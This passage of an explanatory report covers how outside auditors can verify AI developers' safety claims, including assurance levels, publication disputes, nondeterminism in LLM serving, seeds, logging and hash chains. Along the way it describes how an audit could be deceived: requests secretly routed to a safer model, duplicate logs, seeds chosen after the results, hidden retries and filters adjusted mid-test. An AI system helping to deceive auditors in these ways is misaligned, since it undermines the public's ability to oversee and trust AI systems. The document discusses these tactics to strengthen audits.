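In December the companies agreed dates for carrying it out. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they must hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 but have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for the controls. Stan lists a roadmap for the technical controls among the December commitments. An auditor who signs in December may therefore be agreeing to assess controls for which the company has no standards yet. But a company with a public deadline needs an auditor's signature, so December is a good time for the auditor to insist on frozen versions, full logs and the right to publish.

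A common standards body could replace these separate agreements. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing one before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

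The three companies hope to launch their body by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This differs greatly from the model, the brokers' regulator, which is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A shared body could still usefully keep frozen versions of systems from several developers and run the same tests on all of them, which no single auditor can easily do, although the companies being tested would also be its founders.

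### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can both support a claim but deserve different degrees of trust, depending on how much the auditor had to take on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see how much the auditor relied on the developer's word. The auditor's access should increase with the level, and may extend to the model's inner workings, the training process, computing power allocation, governance records and staff interviews.

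AAL-1 was the best current practice when the paper came out in January 2026. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. To check the running claim, an AAL-1 auditor might send new requests over a remote connection and accept the developer's assurance that they go to version 3.

An AAL-2 audit requires more non-public information than an AAL-1 audit, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. The auditor might inspect the developer's run records directly, interview the people who chose the reported result, and ask whether staff use a less restricted version of the system internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

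At AAL-3 the auditor assumes even less about the company's systems and processes. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter. In the running example, such deception would include a developer secretly sending the auditor's requests to a safer model or keeping a second set of logs. To rule it out, the auditor would need access to check the systems and records itself, without relying on the developer to select them. The paper considers neither level technically or organizationally feasible yet, and proposes research and pilot audits to make them feasible.

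METR's work inside Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, though the paper came out nine months before that work began. The White House accord doesn't specify a level, so its auditors could work at any feasible level.

A high level doesn't make up for a small test. If an auditor with excellent access ran only 50 trials and saw no prohibited answers, the upper 95% bound on their rate would still be about 5.8%, far above the limit in the claim. An audit report should therefore give the level and the number of trials separately.

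### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies feared for their trade secrets and worried that evaluators working on their premises could take information to rivals.

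Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two sources. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. It said that those it has worked with before decide their own methods and findings and what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

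Anthropic's exception for new firms could matter, because the accord's deadlines may bring in auditors that have not worked with the company before. The company's reason for the exception is plausible, since a newcomer can misread a result, but a right to comment on a draft and correct factual errors would address that. A right of approval also lets the company block an accurate report.

OpenAI's reply seems to conflict with the contract excerpts it published in November 2025. The excerpts required testers to submit any publication for written approval, and treated all outputs from a model as confidential if OpenAI had not released that version by the proposed publication date. If an auditor found a 4% rate of prohibited answers in a pre-release version and OpenAI then released an improved version instead, the auditor could not publish the 4% figure without OpenAI's permission. One excerpt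 ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI may have relaxed its terms since then, but an auditor should get the newer position written into the contract.

OpenAI had milder forms of control over the report from the recent METR and Redwood investigation. It could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after its comments. The investigators praised the access and said that, apart from exclusions they identified, the report omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions. That is reassuring, but readers cannot see where the emphasis has shifted, even though they can see where a passage is missing. Publishing the company's comments alongside the report would help.

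The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came from METR's work inside Anthropic and examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can redact non-public information. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk in the report, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and state whether its findings depended on them, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

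These disclosure rights are the least an auditor should accept, but they still leave a serious gap because an expert who has only the published report cannot repeat the analysis. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second expert opinion would be most valuable in such a case.

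Redaction should do less harm to a countable claim. In the running example, publishing the numbers of requests, trials and prohibited answers, along with the decision rule and the verdict, would reveal no recipe and probably no trade secret. The contract can list these items as exempt from redaction and give the developer a fixed period to comment on the rest.

Money can influence an auditor even when the contract allows free publication. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. An assessor who hopes for another contract may still prefer not to embarrass the client. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and Accenture, one of its evaluators, each expect to invest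 at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Publication does not guarantee a response either. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no publicly documented company response that was specific, proportionate and attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so the share they ignored may be lower than 86%, but outsiders cannot tell which problems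 were fixed without a documented response. An auditor can ask for a written reply by a set date and the right to test the corrected version. If the developer also keeps the old version, the auditor can run both to see whether the correction worked.

### Weighing secrecy against checkability

Some secrecy protects the public. A full record of the running test might contain working steps for making dangerous chemicals, and a detailed description of the filters would help people get round them. Anthropic gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding safety evidence. Commercially sensitive information can also bear on safety or national security. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists protecting American intellectual property from theft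 by adversaries among the aims of the June executive order. Giving more people deep access also increases the risk of a leak.

But a developer could use the same reasons to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. In those cases, redaction cannot satisfy both sides.

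The best compromise is to withhold sensitive material from the public but share it with a second auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version while boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report. Part of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. A second auditor could work under the same conditions, with access to the first auditor's complete file and the frozen model. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarize material too sensitive to share directly. That seems weaker for this purpose, since someone would then have to check the summaries against documents the auditor cannot see.

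Two of the protections under discussion in October would make a second audit harder. One would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but the Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, so the rule could leave nobody suitable to do a second audit. The rule would do less damage if it applied to individuals rather than whole organizations.

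The other arrangement would have the company's employees observe auditors as they work. An employee who saw an auditor draw new requests for a test in progress could warn colleagues, who could adjust the filters before the auditor sent those requests. The company can protect its secrets with less risk to the test by checking what auditors take out of the building.

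## Where the variation comes from and what fixing a seed achieves

An auditor who has a frozen copy of the model and control over its settings may still fail to reproduce the developer's replies word for word. The auditor can remove some causes of variation, though this usually slows the model down, but can only measure others.

### Sampling, and what a seed fixes

Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request can begin with one of only four words. The model refuses if the first word is "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" and complies if it is "Here" or "Sure". To choose the word, the software gives each one a section of the range from 0 to 1 equal in length to its probability, takes the next number from its random number generator, and picks the word whose section contains that number.

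| Opening word | Probability, run 1 | Range, run 1 | Probability, run 2 | Range, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.6000 | 0 to 0.6000 | 0.5995 | 0 to 0.5995 |
| Unfortunately | 0.2500 | 0.6000 to 0.8500 | 0.2500 | 0.5995 to 0.8495 |
| Here | 0.1000 | 0.8500 to 0.9500 | 0.1000 | 0.8495 to 0.9495 |
| Sure | 0.0500 | 0.9500 to 1 | 0.0505 | 0.9495 to 1 |

Suppose seed 7 makes the generator produce 0.8497 first, and in run 1 this number picks "Unfortunately". Anyone who restarts the generator with seed 7 will get 0.8497 again and, if the probabilities are the same, the same word. Each later number picks the next word in the same way, so the whole reply repeats.

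In run 2, a tiny numerical difference moves 0.0005 of probability from "Sorry" to "Sure". The seed and the draw are the same, but 0.8497 now falls in the range for "Here", and the model gives the recipe. The generator's second number is also the same in both runs, but the model computes the probabilities for the second word from the text so far, which now differs between the runs. From this point on, the shared seed no longer keeps the runs the same.

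Such an accident is unlikely for any one word. Three boundaries moved by 0.0005 each, so only 0.15% of draws would change the choice. But if every word in a 500-word reply carried the same risk, two runs with the same seed would diverge at some point in about 53% of cases. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for 350 requests sent to Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then at six per second. Typically, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost none of the text after it matched.

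At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so a tiny change in the probabilities affects its choice only when the top two words are nearly tied. This happens fairly often over a long reply, which is why Larsen's models could change their wording even at that setting.

### Rounding and the load on a shared server

The tiny numerical differences come from rounding. Computers usually store the numbers in these calculations in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits. Between 1,024 and 2,048, for instance, a common 16-bit format can represent only whole numbers. *Notes & Learnings* (2025) gives the example of adding 1,230, 23.4 and 23.4. Adding from left to right gives 1,253.4, which rounds to 1,253, and then 1,276.4, which rounds to 1,276. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and the total of 1,276.8 rounds to 1,277. A language model adds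 up long lists of numbers at every step, so the order of addition can slightly change its probabilities.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the order of additions varies mainly because servers process requests together in batches of varying size. To keep the chip busy, the software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches. The rounding in one user's reply therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many people had assumed that the order varied because graphics chips do many additions at once and finish them unpredictably, but the same calculation on the same chip normally gives identical results.

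To test this, He and colleagues asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a commentary on the experiment, the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. The researchers then replaced the routines for the model's main operations with batch-invariant ones, which add up a request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new routines were slower. In one test reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

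Auditors need to know whether server load changes a model's score as well as its wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three loads: eight problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. The share of correct answers stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because changes from right to wrong nearly cancelled changes from wrong to right.

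If harmful answers behave in the same way, load will change the verdicts on individual requests much more than the overall rate. An auditor who compares rates can then mostly ignore load, unless the result is close to the limit, where a shift of 0.3 percentage points matters because it is a fifth of the 1.5% allowed in the running claim.

### Hardware, expert routing and updates

The order of addition also depends on the type of chip, the number of chips that share the model, and the version of the serving software. Xin and colleagues found that two settings of one routine gave different results for 31 of 32 values, while 18 settings of another gave identical results. Engineers can't tell from the source code which settings will match, so they have to run them. An auditor who runs an open model on two chips, when the developer used eight, should therefore expect some replies to differ from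 the developer's even with the same seeds.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which adds another source of variation. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different expert, which may change the probabilities by much more than the rounding error did. Hydari and Iqbal's *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists the load on the experts among the causes of variation that fixing a seed usually cannot remove in a commercial service.

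Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert can process at once, so other users' text can fill the preferred expert and push a token elsewhere. Fixing the order of addition would not solve this, because the reply depends on other people's requests. Xin and colleagues' method assumes that replies do not depend on other requests. That assumption held for the mixture-of-experts model they tested, but an auditor should ask whether it holds for the model under audit.

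A developer can also change the model or its servers between two tests. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 November the name "chat-latest" began to point to a newer version of the model, and that OpenAI will update it regularly. An auditor who tests "chat-latest" before and after such a change has tested two models under one name. OpenAI announced that change, but users may only suspect others. In spring 2026 users complained for weeks that Claude Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic denied that any changes it had made were meant to free computing resources for other projects, which does not settle whether the model changed.

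Changes to the servers can alter a system's outputs even when the model stays the same. OpenAI (2023) told developers that it might change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. A frozen copy of the whole system removes this source of variation. A dated version name helps less, because the company can still change the servers that run that version.

### Tools, websites and the judge model

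An AI agent, a system that uses a model to take actions such as searching the web, may get a different result because its environment has changed. Suppose an agent finds a prohibited recipe on a website on Monday and passes it on, and the site removes the page on Tuesday. A rerun with the same seed will then make the system look safer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot keep a webpage or database entry unchanged, or prevent a connection from timing out. The model's input can also change if the harness inserts the date, retrieved documents or memories of earlier sessions.

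The auditor can save the original search results and feed them to the agent again. This works only while the agent repeats its original actions. If it words its second search differently, there is no saved result to return, and the auditor must either let the agent use the live web or stop the trial. A simulated website that can answer any search avoids this problem but may be less realistic.

The judge model adds variation after the tested model has finished, since it is subject to the same rounding and updates. Different judge models may also differ in which details they rate as important. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two advanced models graded the importance of the same details from medical consultations. Their agreement was 0.177 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With written grading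 instructions, agreement between two models was 0.662, but that comparison used a different pair of models and more details, so the instructions may not explain the whole increase.

An auditor can measure the variation that comes from the judge model by scoring the same stored replies several times, and then with a second judge, without rerunning the tested model. If the rate of prohibited answers moves from 0.8% to 1.6% when only the judge changes, more trials of the tested model will not resolve the disagreement.

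### Deterministic serving in 2026

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can now remove much of the variation caused by server load. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models, offer deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang team built its mode on the Thinking Machines routines.

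These modes work better on some models than on others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four configurations, two for each program. The tests checked whether the raw scores for the next token stayed identical to the last bit when the batch changed, when the server split up the prompt differently, when text was processed all at once instead of generated token by token, and when the server reused stored work from earlier requests. Three configurations passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons of every kind with Gemma 3 4B.

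This is a stricter test than repeating the text, because most such differences are too small to change the chosen word. Still, an auditor should try the mode on the model being audited before relying on it. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Their machine-checked proofs show that, under stated assumptions, scheduling and stored work cannot change the engine's scores.

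Reduced speed has been a serious objection to deterministic serving. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed a deterministic reply to ten that did not, the server had to process the whole batch with slower routines, and its throughput was 56% lower than with eleven ordinary requests. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant routines reduce throughput by up to 74%, and proposes filling batches to a constant size instead. Gond and colleagues' own system generates text at full speed, then checks it using a fixed order of addition and redoes any part that fails, so most of the slowdown is limited to the requests that need determinism. They list auditing as one use that needs it.

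By November 2026 the slowdown had shrunk much further. Xin and colleagues' system keeps the fast routines but fixes in advance the values that determine which one the server uses. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. It also repeated all 512 seeded replies exactly at temperature 1 for each of three models, even when the other requests in the batch changed. SGLang's mode did so only if the other requests used the same kind of sampling. In any case, speed is a weak reason to refuse an audit of a few hundred requests, because the developer can run them on a separate server without slowing anyone else down.

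### Which commercial interfaces still accept a seed

An auditor who reaches a model through a company's public interface has far less control. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists a seed setting as a feature still in testing. OpenAI promises only its "best effort" and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed". Each response can include a "system fingerprint", a code for the server configuration, so users can tell when it changes. Replies may occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint match.

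OpenAI also seems to be phasing out the seed setting. It recommends a newer interface, Responses, for new projects. In the OpenAI forum post *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reported finding no seed setting in Responses and seeing it marked as deprecated in the older interface. OpenAI has also archived its guide, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023). Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, still documents the setting in *reproducible output*. Like OpenAI, it offers only best-effort reproducibility, and it warns that requests allowing longer replies will generally be less deterministic.

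Some interfaces restrict temperature as well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings, and says some values cause an error. Users also cannot turn off the reasoning these models do before answering.

When a setting causes an error, the auditor at least knows that something is wrong. OpenRouter passes requests on to many developers' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the service ignores settings such as temperature for that model. An auditor could therefore request temperature zero, record it in good faith and publish a result obtained at another temperature. Before relying on a setting, the auditor should confirm with the developer that the interface applies it.

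### Why a repeatable test can miss failures

As the earlier example with "Sorry" and "Sure" showed, a test at temperature zero can miss failures that users meet regularly. It can also overstate how often failures occur. If the prohibited opening had a 51% probability, the test would record a failure every time.

Using one fixed seed at the normal temperature can be just as misleading. Suppose a test has 500 requests, each with the run 1 probabilities from the table, and the harness resets the generator to seed 7 before each one. Every reply then starts from the same draw, 0.8497, and is a refusal. The developer reports no failures in 500 trials. With independent draws, 15% of the replies, or about 75, would give the recipe. If the seed's first draw had been 0.97, the test would have recorded 500 failures. The 500 trials share one draw for the opening word, so they provide much less information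 than 500 independent trials would.

A developer could also choose the seed after seeing the results. This is as misleading as rerunning a test until it passes, except that the published result would be exactly reproducible.

The auditor solves both problems by supplying a different seed for every trial, after the developer has registered the claim. With deterministic serving, the test is then repeatable and also samples the range of replies users will get. The temperature should stay at the product's normal setting, as the claim specifies.

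Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, warn more generally that researchers who rely on determinism may neglect to check whether a finding survives the variation that matters, though they do not object to making numbers easy to repeat. For a safety claim, this variation includes new draws, new requests and ordinary server load, so a refusal rate that holds only for one list of seeds would be of no use to the public.

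### When to ask for exact replay

How much variation the auditor can remove depends mainly on who controls the server.

| Source | If the auditor or a cooperating developer controls the server | Through a public interface |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Remove, with a recorded seed for each trial | Measure, with repeated trials |
| Rounding and batch size | Remove, with a deterministic mode tested on this model | Measure |
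| Hardware and software | Remove, by using the same set-up | Measure, as far as reruns on different days reveal it |
| Expert routing | Usually remove, unless other requests can fill an expert | Measure |
| Model updates | Remove, with a frozen copy | Reduce, with a dated version name |
| Tools and websites | Remove, with saved or simulated responses | The same, if the auditor runs the tools |
| Judge model | Remove its run-to-run variation with a frozen judge; measure disagreement between judges | Measure both |

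Exact replay is worth requesting when the dispute is about a particular reply or whether the records are authentic, and it can help expose a substituted model. Researchers can also use deterministic runs to check their own findings. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues report that an apparent jump in their tool's coverage of safety principles disappeared when they repeated the experiment deterministically.

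A replay adds no evidence about the failure rate, so an auditor should not require one before accepting a claim about that rate. Someone with access only to the public interface also cannot demand a replay from the company's ordinary servers. A deterministic server may also use different routines from the product named in the claim. Xin and colleagues found no significant difference in mathematics accuracy between their system and SGLang's deterministic mode, so the different routines may matter little, but they could still affect refusal rates.

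The parties have to agree on replay before the original test, because that test must itself run deterministically. They should also decide how many trials to replay. In the 200-request test, relabelling a single prohibited answer as a refusal would turn a failure into a pass. An auditor who replayed 60 trials chosen at random would have only a 30% chance of including the altered one, so it makes sense to replay all 200. If the developer ran the test on its ordinary servers, the auditor should use the requests for fresh trials instead.

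## What to record in every run

An auditor can rarely count on replaying a test exactly, so the record made during the test is often the only evidence of what the tester asked and what the model wrote. The record also has to include the model's settings, because changing them can greatly change its scores.

### How much the settings can change a score

According to ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A reader who compares 100% with 79% will think Astra did better, although Fable leads on the standard setup. Neither Astra score is wrong, but each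 means little unless the record names the setup used.

The token budget can matter as much. In the UK AISI hacking test described earlier, a tenfold increase in tokens raised performance by up to 59%. If a developer reports that an agent failed a hacking task, the auditor needs to know the token limit and how many tokens each trial used. An agent that stopped on its own after 2 million tokens provides different evidence from one that was still working when it reached a limit of 10 million.

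In the third case, the parties disagreed about which product had been tested. Before the November 2026 US midterms, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) that 14% of the answers collected in October were wrong or outdated, including one in three of Claude's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results through the web interface. If the log records the interface used for each answer, anyone can calculate a separate error rate for each interface. But only Anthropic knows for certain which safeguards were active on each interface, so the log should also show who supplied each entry.

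### The entries, and the disputes they settle

| Entry | What to write down | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and provider | Dated version name, and the company running the servers | Whether both parties tested the same model |
| Interface | Chat product, developer interface or private connection | Whether the result applies to what users get |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and related settings, and whether the interface applied them | Whether different settings explain a gap |
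| Seed | One per trial, or "not available" | Whether someone picked a favourable seed |
| Reasoning effort | The level, and whether it is the product's default | Whether one party let the model think for longer |
| System prompt | The full text | Whether extra instructions caused the refusals |
| Safeguards | Each filter, on or off, and who confirmed it | Whether the model or a filter blocked the answer |
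| Harness and code version | Tools, memory, and an identifier for the exact code | Whether the control code changed the result |
| Token budget | The limit, and the number used in each trial | Whether the model failed or ran out of tokens |
| Retries | The rule, and every attempt | Whether the harness discarded unwelcome replies |
| Trials per item | The number planned and the number completed | Whether someone stopped early or kept going |
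| Inputs and outputs | Complete text, including tool results | What the model wrote |
| Judge model | Version, instructions, and every label it gave | Whether the model or the scoring changed |
| Excluded items | Each item, the reason, and when the tester decided | Whether someone removed failures after seeing them |
| Errors | Time-outs, crashes and cut-off replies | Whether missing replies could hide failures |
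| Time | Start and end of each trial | Whether an update came between two tests |

The provider matters even for an openly available model. NAAIMES warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For example, one may accept less text at a time or use quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer digits. NAAIMES recommends trying a few items first and investigating any large discrepancy with the developer's published scores. Auditors should also log any settings they change during this check. Otherwise, they could keep changing settings until the scores match and mistake the match for independent confirmation.

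The date can affect which answers are correct. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of asking who the current prime minister of Canada is. An answer about voting deadlines may also be correct in September but wrong in October.

Retries can hide most failures. Suppose a system gives prohibited answers in 10% of attempts, independently each time. If the harness resends the request once after every prohibited answer and keeps only the second reply, the recorded rate will be 1%, below the 1.5% limit in the running claim. A log of all attempts would show the original 10%.

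Excluding even a few trials can change the verdict. If the 200-request test produces no prohibited answers, the upper 95% confidence bound is 1.49%. Dropping one trial because of an error leaves the bound at 1.49% after rounding, but dropping two raises it to 1.502% and leaves the claim undecided. The cause of the errors also matters. If ten replies are missing because a filter crashed on dangerous text, the share of prohibited answers could be from 0% to 5%. The report should give both figures rather than dividing by 190 without saying so.

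The code version should cover the test items as well as the harness. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points to OpenAI's report on o3, where OpenAI used a published test of laboratory protocols but replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but scores on the two versions were not comparable. NAAIMES recommends numbering the versions of an evaluation so that readers can tell a major redesign from a bug fix.

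Testers also need to record the runs before the final one. NAAIMES advises them to label each log as debugging, development or final, and to list the settings they tried and rejected. It also suggests dividing the items into separate sets, with two to five items for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70 to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings and 20 to 30% for the reported result. If an auditor adjusts the prompts on the same requests that produce the final score, the failure rate may not hold for other requests.

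### A sample record

This invented example records one trial in a test of the running claim. The tester fills in the first nine rows once per run and the rest once per trial.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Run and purpose | Run 3, final; runs 1 and 2 were for debugging, on five other requests |
| System | Version 3, dated 20 October 2026, on the developer's servers |
| Interface | Public chat product, through an auditor's account |
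| Sampling | Temperature 1 (stated by developer); seed not available |
| Reasoning effort | Medium, the product default |
| System prompt and filters | Product's usual prompt, full text in file 2; both filters on (stated by developer) |
| Harness | Code version a41f9c2; no tools; limit of 4,000 tokens per reply |
| Retry rule | Resend once if the connection fails before any text arrives; never after a reply |
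| Trials | One for each of 200 requests |
| Request | Number 57, full text in file 3 |
| Time | 9 November 2026, 14:02:11 to 14:02:58 UTC |
| Attempts | Two; the first timed out with no text |
| Reply | 612 tokens, ended normally, full text in file 4 |
| Judge | Judge version 2, instructions in file 5; label "prohibited", because the reply contains step 4 on the list |
| Human check | Agrees with the judge |
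| Excluded | No |

This answer alone keeps the test from supporting the claim, so the developer will examine it closely. If the developer objects that the auditor kept asking until the model complied, the auditor can show that the first attempt returned no text. If the developer says the judge misread the reply, both sides can open file 4. An objection that the filters were off would be harder to settle, because the only evidence in the log that they were on is the developer's own statement.

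### What the main guidance asks for

The US government's guidance on recording tests still seems to be in draft. NIST announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with comments due by 31 March. In early December, the news list of NIST's AI centre showed no final version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on 24 November about another kind of test, which measures how much people's performance on a task improves when they have access to an AI system (uplift). Comments on that draft are open until 22 February 2027.

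AI 800-2 is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks, mainly of capability. In their comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University say it tells evaluators to document their settings, track results, and consider reporting scores for each item as well as totals. The draft lists the number of trials per item as a setting that evaluators choose by weighing cost against uncertainty. It calls releasing transcripts, the full text of what a model did during a test, an "emerging" practice.

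The Princeton researchers want stronger rules on repeated runs and transcripts. They argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. They also recommend publishing how much each task's result varied between runs. To support requiring transcripts, they cite a test of customer-service agents in which the most common violations, incorrect charges and refunds, did not show in the final scores. Auditors therefore have good reason to require transcripts, at least for agents.

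NAAIMES's guidance gives more detailed instructions for the log. It is the network's first best-practice document and builds on AI 800-2, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES wants evaluators to keep full inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, and to log the judge model's work separately. It also wants them to record the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates, scoring configuration, reasoning effort and safeguards, and to check the judge's labels against human judgements on a representative sample.

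This guidance covers most of the table above but has some important omissions. Its sampling settings include temperature but not seeds, and it has no rules for reporting retries or excluded items, or for protecting logs from later changes. The interpretation of results and tests of agents and safeguards are out of scope, although the guidance says many of its practices also apply to agents. AISI reports that the network's next work will focus particularly on agents.

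STREAM covers what a developer should publish about chemical and biological tests rather than what to store. Its checklist includes the exact model version, active safeguards, number of items and runs, uncertainty, an example item with a response, and whether anyone compared the automatic scorer with human graders or other automatic scorers. It also includes any notable disagreements over what the results mean, which few other guides mention. The summary checklist has no line for seeds, retries, code version or complete outputs.

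STREAM, which was designed in consultation with 23 experts, states that it assesses the quality of reporting, not of the test. A developer could therefore meet the standard with a clear report on a poor test. Outsiders can also use it to grade published reports. Reed (2025) used it to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

ISED's guide adds conflicts of interest to the minimum contents of a report. It also says that evaluators should disclose the judge model's prompt and version, and how far humans checked its output. For an audit of the running claim, NAAIMES's list is the best starting point for the log, and STREAM's list is the best starting point for the published report. The parties would have to add their own rules on seeds, retries, exclusions and alterations.

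### Showing that nobody has altered the log

Anyone who holds a log file can edit it. A cryptographic hash function makes later edits detectable by turning a file of any length into a short string called a digest, which is always 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same digest, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest.

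At the end of the test, the tester calculates the log's digest and gives it to the other party or someone both trust. Months later, anyone with the log can recalculate the digest and compare it with the original. If someone has changed the label on request 57 from "prohibited" to "refused", the two digests will not match. This check covers all 200 trials in seconds and, unlike a replay, does not need the model.

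A developer running its own test could still edit the log before depositing the digest. A hash chain reduces this opportunity. If *r*ᵢ is the record of trial *i* and *H* is the hash function, the digest for that trial is *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ), so each digest depends on all the earlier records. The harness sends each digest to the auditor as soon as the trial ends. In a run of 200 trials, anyone who later changes the record of trial 57 would have to change its digest and the 143 after it, but the auditor already holds them. The parties must fix the number of trials in advance. Otherwise, someone could stop the chain early and present the shorter log as complete.

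*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether the layout of instructions affects the programs that two dated versions of OpenAI models write. Before starting, Panossian obtained a signed timestamp for the analysis plan's digest, which shows that a file with that digest existed by a given time. Panossian then used a random number that NIST published later to assign the layouts, and so could not have adjusted the plan to suit the assignment. After one of the study's two stages, Panossian recalculated 1,280 digests and found no mismatches.

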